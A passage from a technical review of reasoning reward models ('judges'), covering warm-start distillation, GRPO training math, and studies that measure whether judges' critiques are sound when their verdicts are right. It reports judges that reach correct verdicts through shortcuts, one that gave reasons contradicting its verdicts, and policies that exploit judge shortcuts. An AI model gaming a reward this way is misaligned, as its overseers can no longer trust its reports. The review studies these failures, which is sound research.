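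The smaller model may explain part of the difference, as Chen and colleagues would predict, but the task may explain more of it. All of Li and colleagues' traces concerned the one skill they tested. Their teacher had also helped build the pairs, so its traces could have taught the student to recognise texts made that way.

Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose judges, RM-R1 and RRM, at the same size. Neither had been trained on this task or seen the teacher's traces about authors. On the unseen genres they scored 89.7% and 89.3%, well above the students trained in only one stage on writing style. Much of what those students lacked was probably a general ability to compare two texts carefully, which they could have learned from traces on almost any subject.

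### The training curves and the sickle-cell pair

Chen and colleagues also tracked their 14-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. Without a warm start, its responses grew steadily longer as it learned to reason, but its reward dropped sharply near the end. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause. With a warm start, the responses started out longer, became shorter and then grew again, while the reward rose smoothly.

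This is decent evidence that the traces teach the judge to reason at greater length, although the other run shows that reinforcement learning can do so too. The evidence on stability is weaker because the curves show only one run of each kind, and the two runs used different reward formulas, so the heights of their reward curves aren't comparable. Developers can also often recover from a late collapse by going back to an earlier copy of the model.

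The sickle-cell pair comes from the same comparison at the same size. The judge trained without a warm start also wrote weighted criteria, giving relevance 40%, comprehensiveness 30% and clarity 30%. It left out accuracy, which the warm-started judge had put first. Chen and colleagues attribute the warm-started judge's better criteria to knowledge it acquired during distillation.

The two critiques differ much more clearly in their criteria than in their medical knowledge. The warm-started judge called several items on the bare list inaccurate or uncommon, but one of these, vision loss, is a known complication because the disease can damage the retina. The judge also gave the list no credit for jaundice and swollen hands and feet, which are classic signs that appear only on that list. It had learned that accuracy matters in a medical answer, but had not learned enough medicine to assess it.

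One example can show that a judge trained without traces sometimes overlooks accuracy, but not how often, or whether the warm-started judge makes the same mistake on other pairs. Chen and colleagues also chose the example to illustrate their method. A more informative test would count how often each judge lists accuracy among its criteria across a few hundred medical questions, and how often its factual claims are true.

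### Judges trained without a teacher's critiques

Several developers have skipped the teacher's critiques. J1, a family of judges built on Llama 3.1, is one of the clearer examples because it starts from ordinary chat models. Xu and colleagues list it as using no distilled judgements and give its published RewardBench scores as 85.7% with 8 billion parameters and 93.3% with 70 billion. Chen and colleagues report 70.4% and 84.0% for Llama models of those sizes without judge training, but the papers used different prompts, so the gains are approximate.

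The smaller J1 roughly matches RM-R1's 7-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench, where RM-R1 scored 85.2%, and is three points ahead on RM-Bench. It is nearly four points behind on PPE Correctness, a set of comparisons in which one answer is verifiably right. JudgeLRM, another judge trained by reinforcement learning without teacher traces, scores much lower, at 75.2% on RewardBench and 53.1% on RMB according to Chen and colleagues. These results show that a judge can do well without a teacher's critiques, but they can't isolate what the critiques would have added because the judges differ in base model, size and training data.

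Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. For one version of TIR-Judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 10,000 traces, including code, and the student imitated those with correct verdicts before reinforcement learning. The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher. Xu and colleagues first trained it with reinforcement learning, then sampled four traces per prompt from it. For each prompt, they kept at most one trace that was correct, well formatted and free of code errors, preferring short traces with few program runs. They then fine-tuned the original model on the kept traces, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

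On six benchmarks of paired answers, TIR-Judge-Zero, which is trained without a teacher, scores an average of 1.3 points higher than the distilled judge when both have 4 billion parameters. With 8 billion, their averages are within 0.3 points of each other, but the distilled judge is 5.4 points better on a test of instruction following, and TIR-Judge-Zero is 2.7 points better on PPE Correctness.

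TIR-Judge-Zero still had a supervised warm start, but on traces it had written itself. The comparison therefore suggests that, for these Qwen3 models, the traces need not come from a stronger model. It doesn't test whether a judge can skip supervised training. TIR-Judge-Zero also went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, while Xu and colleagues describe only one for the distilled judge. The extra rounds might have made up for weaker traces.

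### Base models that have already learned from a teacher

RRM, which looks like the strongest case against the warm start, began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a set of Qwen models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's output. Chen and colleagues put that earlier training set at 800,000 examples, about 90 times as many as they used for their own warm start. RRM itself used no critique traces, only reinforcement learning on about 420,000 preference pairs, and its 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.2% on RewardBench, almost the same as RM-R1.

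RRM was trained without a teacher's critiques, but it had already learned to reason at length from a teacher. Some of its labels also came from another model, GPT-4o, which chose the preferred answer in about 80,000 of the training pairs.

Chen and colleagues built judges from ordinary Qwen models and from DeepSeek-distilled ones. They gave the ordinary models a warm start of supervised training on critiques from Claude and o3 before reinforcement learning. They trained the distilled models only with reinforcement learning, using all of the preference data.

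| Size and earlier training | RM-Bench, mathematics | RM-Bench, chat | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, critiques | 67.0 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| 7B, R1's output | 83.9 | 64.0 | 55.1 |
| 14B, critiques | 75.4 | 75.6 | 69.2 |
| 14B, R1's output | 90.5 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| 32B, critiques | 80.2 | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| 32B, R1's output | 91.8 | 74.2 | 69.8 |

At every size, the judges that had learned from R1 score 12 to 17 points higher in mathematics, while those that had learned from critiques score higher in chat and on RMB. This is roughly what one would expect if judges mainly learn long reasoning and problem solving from R1's output, and criteria from the critiques. It also fits the ablation, where the warm start helped with chat but not with reasoning.

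The comparison isn't controlled. The two groups used different prompts, and the largest gap on RMB, 11 points at the smallest model size, may be partly because DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter version from a mathematics-specialised Qwen model. A cleaner experiment would train a DeepSeek-distilled model on the critiques before reinforcement learning and test whether its chat scores rose without any loss in mathematics.

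## What a reward for correct verdicts can and cannot teach

In the second stage, the warm-started judge stops copying the teacher and writes its own critiques of new preference pairs. The only feedback it gets is whether each verdict matched the label.

### One step of training

For each pair, Chen and colleagues draw seven critiques from the current judge. The judge picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the critiques differ and may reach different verdicts. A program reads the verdict at the end of each critique and gives a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

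GRPO converts these rewards into advantages, which show how each critique did relative to the others for the same pair. In a group of *G* critiques with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, critique *i* gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose five of the seven verdicts match the label. The mean reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct critique gets an advantage of about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. (Some software divides by six instead of seven for the standard deviation, which gives +0.59 and −1.46.) Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula removes the scale.

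The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If only one of the seven verdicts matches the label, that critique gets +2.45 and the other six get −0.41 each. This helps when the judge has finally found the right reason, but does harm when the label is wrong, because the one critique that argued for the worse answer is then reinforced most strongly.

The judge's parameters then change to make the tokens of critiques with positive advantages more probable and the tokens of the others less probable. GRPO does this by giving token *t* of critique *i* the value

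$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and maximising the average of these values, taken first over the tokens of each critique, then over the critiques in the group and then over the pairs. Here ρ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the judge wrote the critique. The two differ because Chen and colleagues sample critiques for 1,024 pairs at once and then update the judge on 128 pairs at a time. By the eighth update, the judge has moved away from the version that wrote the critiques.

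Clipping limits this drift. Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so if a token started with a probability of 10%, training stops raising it once it reaches 12% in a rewarded critique, and stops lowering it once it falls to 8% in a penalised one.

### The same credit for every token

The formula uses only the verdict from a critique's content, and every token in the critique gets the same advantage. In the sickle-cell case, the warm-started judge chose the labelled answer. In training, its sensible decision to put accuracy first would have earned the same credit as its mistaken dismissal of vision loss.

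Over thousands of pairs, a step that helps the judge reach correct verdicts appears more often in rewarded critiques than in penalised ones, so it becomes more common. A mistake that seldom affects the verdict gets about as much reward as penalty, so it tends to stay.

Length also matters because the formula averages over each critique's tokens. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token critique gets a fifth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 200-token critique.

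If all seven verdicts match the label, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The same happens if all seven are wrong. A judge that is right 75% of the time on a given pair gives the same verdict all seven times about 13% of the time. At 90% this rises to 48%, and at 95% to 70%. Losing the signal on pairs the judge has nearly mastered does little harm, but the judge also gets no signal on pairs where it always chooses the wrong answer.

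### The pull of the KL penalty

The last term of the formula contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the judge's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. In RM-R1, the reference is the judge as it was just before reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the judge from drifting into odd or unreadable text that happens to end in correct verdicts. For a warm-started judge, it also pulls the judge back toward the teacher's way of writing critiques, including its faults.

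Chen and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001, as do Hu and colleagues for CE-RM, so the penalty is weak. If the judge writes a token with 100 times its original probability, the penalty is roughly 0.005, while typical advantages are around 1. But for habits that don't affect the verdict, the advantages average out to almost zero, so even a weak penalty can be the only consistent influence, keeping those habits close to the original model's.

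In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges on the reasoning and scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then applied GRPO. They left out the penalty because it didn't improve the judges' performance. Two judges can perform equally well even if one has kept much less of what it learned from the teacher, so this result doesn't show how much of the teacher's influence the penalty preserves.

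### Rewards for format and for scores

Chen and colleagues say that a format reward made no significant difference to RM-R1 because the judge had already learned the format from the teacher's traces. When all seven critiques receive the same point, GRPO cancels it by subtracting their mean reward.

In RL without a warm start, the judge earned one point for a correct verdict and one for following the format, so a correct verdict in the wrong format earned as much as a wrong verdict in the right format.

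A judge that grades single answers needs a different reward, because a score can be nearly right. Liu and colleagues' judges give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. If the judge's score is ŝ and the stronger model's is *s*, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

and an invalid output gets −1. An error of one point still earns 0.988 and an error of three points 0.889. GRPO then magnifies these small differences. In a group split evenly between exact scores and scores that are one point off, the advantages are +1 and −1, as they would be for right and wrong verdicts.

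One invalid output changes this. Suppose four of eight outputs give the exact score, three are one point off and one is invalid. The invalid one gets −2.65, the near misses +0.37 and the exact scores +0.39, so the judge learns to produce valid output and almost nothing about scoring. Liu and colleagues' judges produced invalid outputs 5–10% of the time after the supervised stage. At that rate, a third to more than half of groups of eight would contain at least one.

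This may partly explain why they found that reinforcement learning mainly improved the format, bringing ill-formed outputs below 1%.

Hu and colleagues reward the criteria separately from the evaluations. For each request, CE-RM writes four sets of criteria and evaluates both answers twice under each set. Pairing the evaluations of one answer with those of the other gives four comparisons per set, and the set's reward is the share in which the preferred answer scored higher. The reward for an evaluation of the preferred answer is the share of the other answer's evaluations that it outscores, or zero if its format is wrong. GRPO compares criteria only with other criteria for the same request, so the criteria no longer share credit with the evaluation that follows.

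The number of criteria sets seems to matter. CE-RM averaged 77.4% on five benchmarks with four sets and two evaluations of each answer, or 20 outputs per pair. With three sets and three evaluations, or 21 outputs, it averaged 75.3%. But both rewards come from the preference label, so criteria that favour the right answer for a bad reason get as much reward as good ones.

### From right verdicts to sound critiques

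A judge that guessed at random would earn the reward on half of all pairs. Su and colleagues, who propose token-level scores from a teacher instead, point out that critiques of different quality get the same reward if they reach the same verdict.

A verdict reward can still improve critiques on average. Suppose careful checking leads to the right verdict 90% of the time and guessing 50%. With rewards of +1 and −1, careful critiques average 0.8 and guesses average 0, so training favours checking. But suppose the judge also finds a shortcut, such as choosing the better-formatted answer, that is right 85% of the time. The shortcut averages 0.7, only 0.1 less than careful checking. A long check also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, which could erase that difference.

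Anyone who trains a judge on verdicts alone and then trusts its critiques is relying on four assumptions:

1. The label marks the better answer.
2. A judge rarely reaches the right verdict without a sound critique.
3. The verdict follows from the critique, so the judge can't improve one and neglect the other.
4. Sound critiques lead to right verdicts more often than weak ones do, by enough for training to favour them.

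The assumption about labels fails to some extent in every large dataset, and better data would help. The other three assumptions concern the judge, and several groups tested them in 2026 by measuring critique quality directly.

### How often the critique is wrong when the verdict is right

In mathematics, a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning because so many wrong answers are possible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics with judging in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check models' solutions to MATH-500 problems against reference solutions, and to compare the models' critiques of pairs from HelpSteer3 with those of human experts, who had recorded their reasons as well as their preferences.

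Correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics. But on HelpSteer3, flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. The paper's introduction gives a range of 20–30%, but two of these three figures are higher. Claude also wrote most of RM-R1's warm-start traces.

Lucky guesses alone would not account for all the flawed critiques. Claude chose the right answer on 80.4% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. If all its errors were random guesses, an equal number of guesses would be right, or about 24% of its right verdicts, but 33.6% of them had flawed critiques. For Gemini, the figures are 22% and 26.1%. The remaining flawed critiques could reflect shortcuts that happen to work, or they could be valid critiques that made different points from the expert's, which this method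 counts as flawed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 critiques they had assessed by hand. Gemini classified 45 correctly when it compared their main points with those of an expert's critique, but only 36 without the expert's critique. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 42 to 24. Checking a critique seems to be hard for a model unless it has a good one to compare it with. The sample is small, so the method's true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

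*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure called rationale consistency, which is the average share of experts' reasons that a judge also gives. GPT-5 split the experts' HelpSteer3 critiques into separate reasons, such as "Response A exceeds the character limit". The judge lists its own five main reasons, and another model matches them one to one with the experts' reasons.

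In one example, a user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer labelled as better. o3 checked the lengths and noted that the other answer never named the game, and it matched three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini matched none of them and instead praised the chosen answer for its emojis and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

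The two models chose the right answer about equally often across the test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. A second expert would probably also miss some of the first one's reasons, so the fair comparison is with the agreement between experts, not with 1. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons were wrong.

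Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide a different goal, and o3-mini's preference for emojis doesn't suggest a hidden goal.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more judges, including both 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference critique for each pair, then checked whether the judge's critique identified the same decisive points. The table gives each judge's verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3, then the percentage of its correct verdicts whose critiques failed this check, on HelpSteer3 and two other collections.

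| Judge | Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Failed critiques, HelpSteer3 | Failed critiques, RewardBench 2 | Failed critiques, PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B, warm-started on critiques | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
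| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

The two RM-R1 judges differ by less than two points in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but the one first trained on Claude's and o3's critiques has far fewer failed critiques than the one that learned to judge from verdict rewards alone. RRM, which also learned to judge from verdict rewards alone, has the most. This suggests that the warm start improves critiques with little effect on accuracy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two RM-R1 judges started from different models and only the warm-started one had a prompt that asked for criteria.

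Gemini's double role is a weakness of this test. For RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, Gemini wrote the references after being told the label, so a judge can fail by disagreeing with it. For HelpSteer3, Gemini only combined the human experts' reviews, and the judges rank in almost the same order there. GPT-5 and Claude also pass easily, so passing doesn't just depend on resembling Google's models.

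### Critiques that come apart from their verdicts

A flawed critique could still determine the verdict, but an experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues suggests that a judge's verdict can also depart from its critique. They trained a judge by rewarding it for matching the experts' reasons, but not for its verdict. The judge learned to give reasons that earned the reward, then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

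Training a judge on verdicts alone can apparently make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 judge this way and had DeepSeek-R1 label the faults in its reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% afterwards. The judge also relied more on style and made more claims that nobody could check against the answers. They infer that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. The figures fit that explanation, but a judge could also produce one-sided praise by comparing the answers and leaving the comparison out of its reasons.

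The rationale consistency of the judge rewarded only for correct verdicts fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on a separate set of creative-writing pairs. Another judge, rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts, chose the labelled answer about as often as the first during training. Good reasons therefore made little difference to the verdict reward, which contradicts the assumption that sound critiques earn that reward often enough for training to favour them.

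Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar loss of detail. Their judge trained on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for one also trained on human critiques. The first judge favoured words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the second more often used "incorrect" or "unusable".

Lai and colleagues' results are more mixed. They trained Qwen3 models of two sizes, once with a verdict reward and once with a reward that also required a sound critique. The columns are the same as before.

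| Model and reward | Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Failed critiques, HelpSteer3 | Failed critiques, RewardBench 2 | Failed critiques, PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict and critique | 73.1 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
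| 14B, verdict and critique | 76.3 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Rewarding correct verdicts clearly made the larger model's critiques worse on all three collections, but it hardly changed those of the 8-billion-parameter model. Such a reward therefore does little to keep a judge's critiques sound, though it doesn't always make them much worse.

None of these experiments takes a judge trained on critiques and measures it before and after reinforcement learning. Such a judge starts with better habits, and a KL penalty could help it keep them, but it could also lose more than a judge that never had them. Running Lai and colleagues' check on the version of RM-R1 from before reinforcement learning would show whether it kept or lost those habits.

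### Whether bad reasons matter if the verdicts are right

The critiques can matter even to a developer who uses only the verdicts, because the judge won't only see answers like those in the tests. A policy changes its answers during training to get higher scores, and a shortcut that worked on the old answers can fail on the new ones. If a judge prefers bulleted lists because good answers often had them, the policy can raise its score by writing more lists.

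Lai and colleagues trained policies with several of their judges and compared the policies' average benchmark scores with two measures of the judges on HelpSteer3. The scores had a correlation of 0.37 with verdict accuracy and 0.95 with the share of pairs on which the judge got both the verdict and the critique right.

This supports the worry about shortcuts, but there were only a handful of judges, and their accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%. Accuracy can't predict much when it varies so little, so judges with a wider range of accuracies would give a fairer comparison.

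### Rewarding the critique itself

The most direct remedy is to reward the critique itself, and the three groups do this in different ways. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and another model, gpt-oss-120b, rates the critique as matching the reference, and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, five of seven verdicts were right. Suppose only two of those five had sound critiques. Under GRPO, these two would now get +1.58 and the other five −0.63. The three critiques that reached the right verdict for bad reasons would go from +0.63 to −0.63. (Lai and colleagues used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a separate model.) The judge can also learn from a group with seven right verdicts if some of the critiques fail the check.

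Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons. The score is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come early in the judge's list, so a judge loses credit for putting minor points ahead of them. If the experts gave four reasons for a pair, a judge whose first, second and fifth reasons match gets (1 + 1 + 3/5)/4 = 0.65. If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it gets only 0.36.

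This reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 to 0.37, from 0.21 with training on verdicts alone, and almost eliminated one-sided praise. It also improved verdict accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, from 70.0% to 79.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 75.7% to 82.0% at 30 billion. On RM-Bench the gains were two to three points.

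On creative writing, rationale consistency ended at 0.25, barely above the untrained model's 0.24. The judge may have learned, in large part, which reasons the HelpSteer3 experts tend to give.

Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the verdict reward instead of multiplying. A wrong verdict gets 0 and a right one gets 1, plus up to 1 more if its main points largely match the expert's. They score the match by F1, which is high only if the judge makes most of the expert's points and few others. If they had scored only the share of the expert's points that the judge covered, the judge could have gotten the bonus by listing everything it could think of.

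Most preference data has no human critiques, so another model, MetaRM, learns to predict the reward for pairs without them. MetaRM has to keep learning while the judge trains, because the judge's critiques change and a fixed version becomes less accurate. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, and a plain verdict reward on the others, worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

The critique reward improved the 7-billion-parameter judge by less than the paper reports. The paper's table gives an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks with the reward and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven scores listed for the judge trained with the reward average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points. The judge improved on all seven benchmarks. Each training step took 26% longer with the reward.

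All these rewards compare the judge's critique with a reference critique, which has to be trustworthy. Human critiques are expensive. They are also incomplete, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the expert missed. Lai and colleagues avoid most of the expense by having Gemini 3 Pro write the references for pairs that have only a label. These references have the same weakness as label-conditioned traces. Gemini may invent a reason, and the judge then has to give the same one to earn the reward.

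## What reinforcement learning adds, and whether the judge surpasses its teacher

A verdict reward does little to keep critiques sound, but it can make a judge more accurate. The size of the gain after a warm start depends on the baseline the judge is compared with. A judge can surpass its teacher in three senses, and each needs different evidence.

### Three senses of going beyond the teacher

In the weakest sense, a judge surpasses its teacher if reinforcement learning improves it beyond what it gained from distillation. Researchers test this by comparing the judge's scores after reinforcement learning with those of the distilled checkpoint, the copy saved after the warm start. They also have to account for the extra data, because reinforcement learning usually adds preference pairs that the warm start left out, and ordinary fine-tuning on those labels might have helped just as much.

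In a stronger sense, a judge surpasses its teacher if it is more accurate overall. To show this, researchers have to run the teacher on the same test with a comparable prompt and use labels that don't come from the teacher.

The judge can also be right on pairs that the teacher gets wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often this happens. Suppose the teacher gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the judge gets 75. The judge might have missed the same 20 pairs as the teacher and 5 others, or it might have gotten those 20 right and missed 25 others. Researchers can only tell which by comparing the two models' judgments on each pair.

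That comparison also needs a baseline. A student that guessed at random on the teacher's 20 errors would get about 10 right. One that had copied the errors would get far fewer, and one that had learned something the teacher hadn't would get more. It would help to run the teacher several times on each pair and count only the errors it makes consistently. Checking the labels would also help, since some apparent errors will be correct verdicts on mislabelled pairs.

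The main results for RM-R1, Think-RM, CE-RM and RM-OPD give only total scores, not pair-by-pair comparisons. They provide evidence on the other two senses of surpassing the teacher, but at least one of the needed scores is missing for most of these judges.

### RM-R1 before and after reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues scored their 32-billion-parameter judge at both stages. They also tried a second stage without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the distilled judge on the full set of labels to give only the preferred answer.

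| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Traces, then answers only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Traces, then RL | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Reinforcement learning improves this judge over its distilled checkpoint by 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB. Each gain is larger than the 0.6 points that the warm start added in the RewardBench ablation.

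The second stage also trained the judge on about 64,000 pairs that weren't in the warm start. The labels on those pairs seem to explain nearly all of the gain on RewardBench, where training on answers alone gets 2.2 of the 2.4 points. Training on answers alone gets only 0.4 of the 2.8 points on RM-Bench, and it makes the judge 6.6 points worse on RMB.

The score on RMB probably drops because a judge trained to give only answers stops writing critiques. Its 65.4% is close to the 65.9% of the answer-only model that never saw a trace. Like the comparison of traces with labels, this control removes the judge's reasoning at test time.

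A closer control would fine-tune the distilled judge on its own critiques of the 64,000 new pairs, keeping only those with correct verdicts. The judge would get the same labels and still write critiques, but without reinforcement learning. Until someone runs this control, RM-R1's scores show that more labels help a judge that still writes critiques, but not that reinforcement learning is the only good way to use those labels.

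The mix of pairs may also explain why reinforcement learning added most on RM-Bench, which Chen and colleagues call the most reasoning-intensive of their three benchmarks. About two thirds of the roughly 72,000 pairs concern reasoning, including 10,000 in mathematics and 8,000 in code.

### When the teacher also supplies the labels

Liu and colleagues gave their teacher, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a larger role. It wrote the reasoning that the Qwen3 students imitated and scored about 164,000 answers, and GRPO rewarded the students for matching those scores. It also scored the 738 test examples.

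Liu and colleagues measured how well the students did with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the value expected if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100.

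| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start, then RL | 85.94 | 89.34 |
| RL without a warm start | 85.10 | 85.99 |

By the formula, the warm start removes about 6% of the remaining squared disagreement at 4 billion parameters and 24% at 8 billion. The 6% reduction could be noise in a test of this size. The 24% reduction suggests that the bigger student made more use of the teacher's reasoning, the opposite of what one would expect if weaker models needed the traces most.

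This comparison measures the value of the warm start but not of reinforcement learning, because it leaves out the distilled checkpoint's score. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved the judges mostly by cutting malformed outputs, in which the judge repeated itself or never stopped writing, from 5–10% to under 1%. The judges reached their best performance after only 100 to 200 steps.

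Fixing the output format can easily look like better judgement. Suppose RM-R1's distilled checkpoint had produced unreadable output on 2.6% of the RewardBench pairs, each counted as an error. If reinforcement learning had fixed only the format, the score would still have risen from 89.0% to 91.4%. The corresponding rates of unreadable output would be 3.5% on RM-Bench and 1.4% on RMB. All three rates are below the one Liu and colleagues saw. Chen and colleagues say their distilled judges had already learned the format, which counts against this explanation, but counting unreadable outputs at each stage would settle the question.

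Reinforcement learning also had less to add in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Their students had already imitated the teacher's scores, so rewarding them for matching those scores added no new information about which answers were good. RM-R1's second stage used labels that Claude and o3 hadn't written. These included human labels for 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2 and labels determined by the inserted bugs in the code pairs. The two results are compatible because reinforcement learning can add more when its labels contain information that the teacher's traces don't.

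Liu and colleagues' test cannot show that a student has overtaken gpt-oss-120b, because it scores students by their agreement with that model. Suppose a teacher judges 85 of 100 pairs correctly, and a student agrees with it on everything except 5 of its 15 errors, which the student gets right. The student is 90% accurate but agrees with the teacher on only 95% of pairs. A perfect copy of the teacher would score higher, with 100% agreement, despite being only 85% accurate. The reward has the same flaw, since it would train the student to make those five errors again.

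Liu and colleagues chose this design because a single fixed reference makes it fairer to compare judges. The scores measure agreement with that reference, which could be mistaken for accuracy. For example, training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter judge that compares two answers from 85.0% to 94.8%, meaning that it then made the same choice as gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of pairs.

Judges with similar agreement scores can also differ greatly in other ways. The two 4-billion-parameter judges in the table are less than a point apart in agreement, yet policies trained against them behaved very differently.

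The length of the teacher's reasoning clearly affected the students. Liu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the traces from each.

| Teacher's effort | Student's average reasoning, in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

The high-effort student is the one that went through both stages, and the other two presumably did as well. If so, reinforcement learning did not turn a judge that had learned brief reasoning into one that reasons at length, and it left a gap of more than nine points between the extremes. The low-effort student also had fewer examples, about 125,000, which may account for part of the gap. (The medium-effort score is identical to that of the judge trained without a warm start. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

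### Larger gains close to the training data

Hong and colleagues report scores for Think-RM before training, after the warm start and after reinforcement learning. These scores are for the version that simply picks the better answer. They trained Think-RM on pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 has similar but more varied and difficult requests, and the other two benchmarks are further from the training data.

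| Test | Untrained | Warm start | Warm start, then RL | Change in average length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 67.47 | 74.86 | 81.53 | 1,336 to 1,019 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.29 | 71.48 | 73.28 | 1,588 to 1,125 |
| RewardBench | 70.95 | 85.44 | 86.35 | 2,267 to 1,423 |
| RM-Bench | 63.79 | 75.19 | 75.06 | 3,229 to 1,799 |

Reinforcement learning adds 6.7 points on held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, 1.8 on HelpSteer3 and 0.9 on RewardBench, and makes no real difference on RM-Bench. The warm start adds between 6 and 15 points on every test. So nearly all of the judge's improvement on the three tests other than HelpSteer2 came from imitating QwQ-32B. Much of what the judge learned from the labels may have been specific to HelpSteer2 and its annotators.

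The version that also predicts the strength of the preference follows this pattern less closely. It gains 1.8 points on HelpSteer2, 3.5 on HelpSteer3, 1.3 on RewardBench and 0.4 on RM-Bench. Its gains on the last two, the most distant tests, are also small. Hong and colleagues write that judges trained in both stages "substantially outperform" the distilled ones on those tests, which is hard to reconcile with gains of 1.3 points at most.

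Reinforcement learning made the judge's output on RM-Bench 44% shorter with no meaningful loss of accuracy, so the judge takes less compute to run. Accuracy scores alone don't show this saving, but it matters when a judge has to evaluate millions of answers.

Specialised judges show the same pattern. After the warm start, reinforcement learning added 7 to 10 points for Li and colleagues' judge of writing style and more than 19 for the Xiaohongshu search judge. Both groups tested their judges on the same task that the training labels covered. A developer with good labels for one narrow task can apparently expect far more from reinforcement learning than the 1 to 3 points RM-R1 gained on general benchmarks.

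### Scores alongside the teacher's

Comparisons with the teacher are rarer. In the table below, a dash marks a score missing from the main published comparison. The rows for TIR-Judge, which can run programs, come from Hu and colleagues, who list it alongside its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | Teacher | Test | Teacher's score | Distilled | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | Average of three | – | 79.2 | 81.2 |
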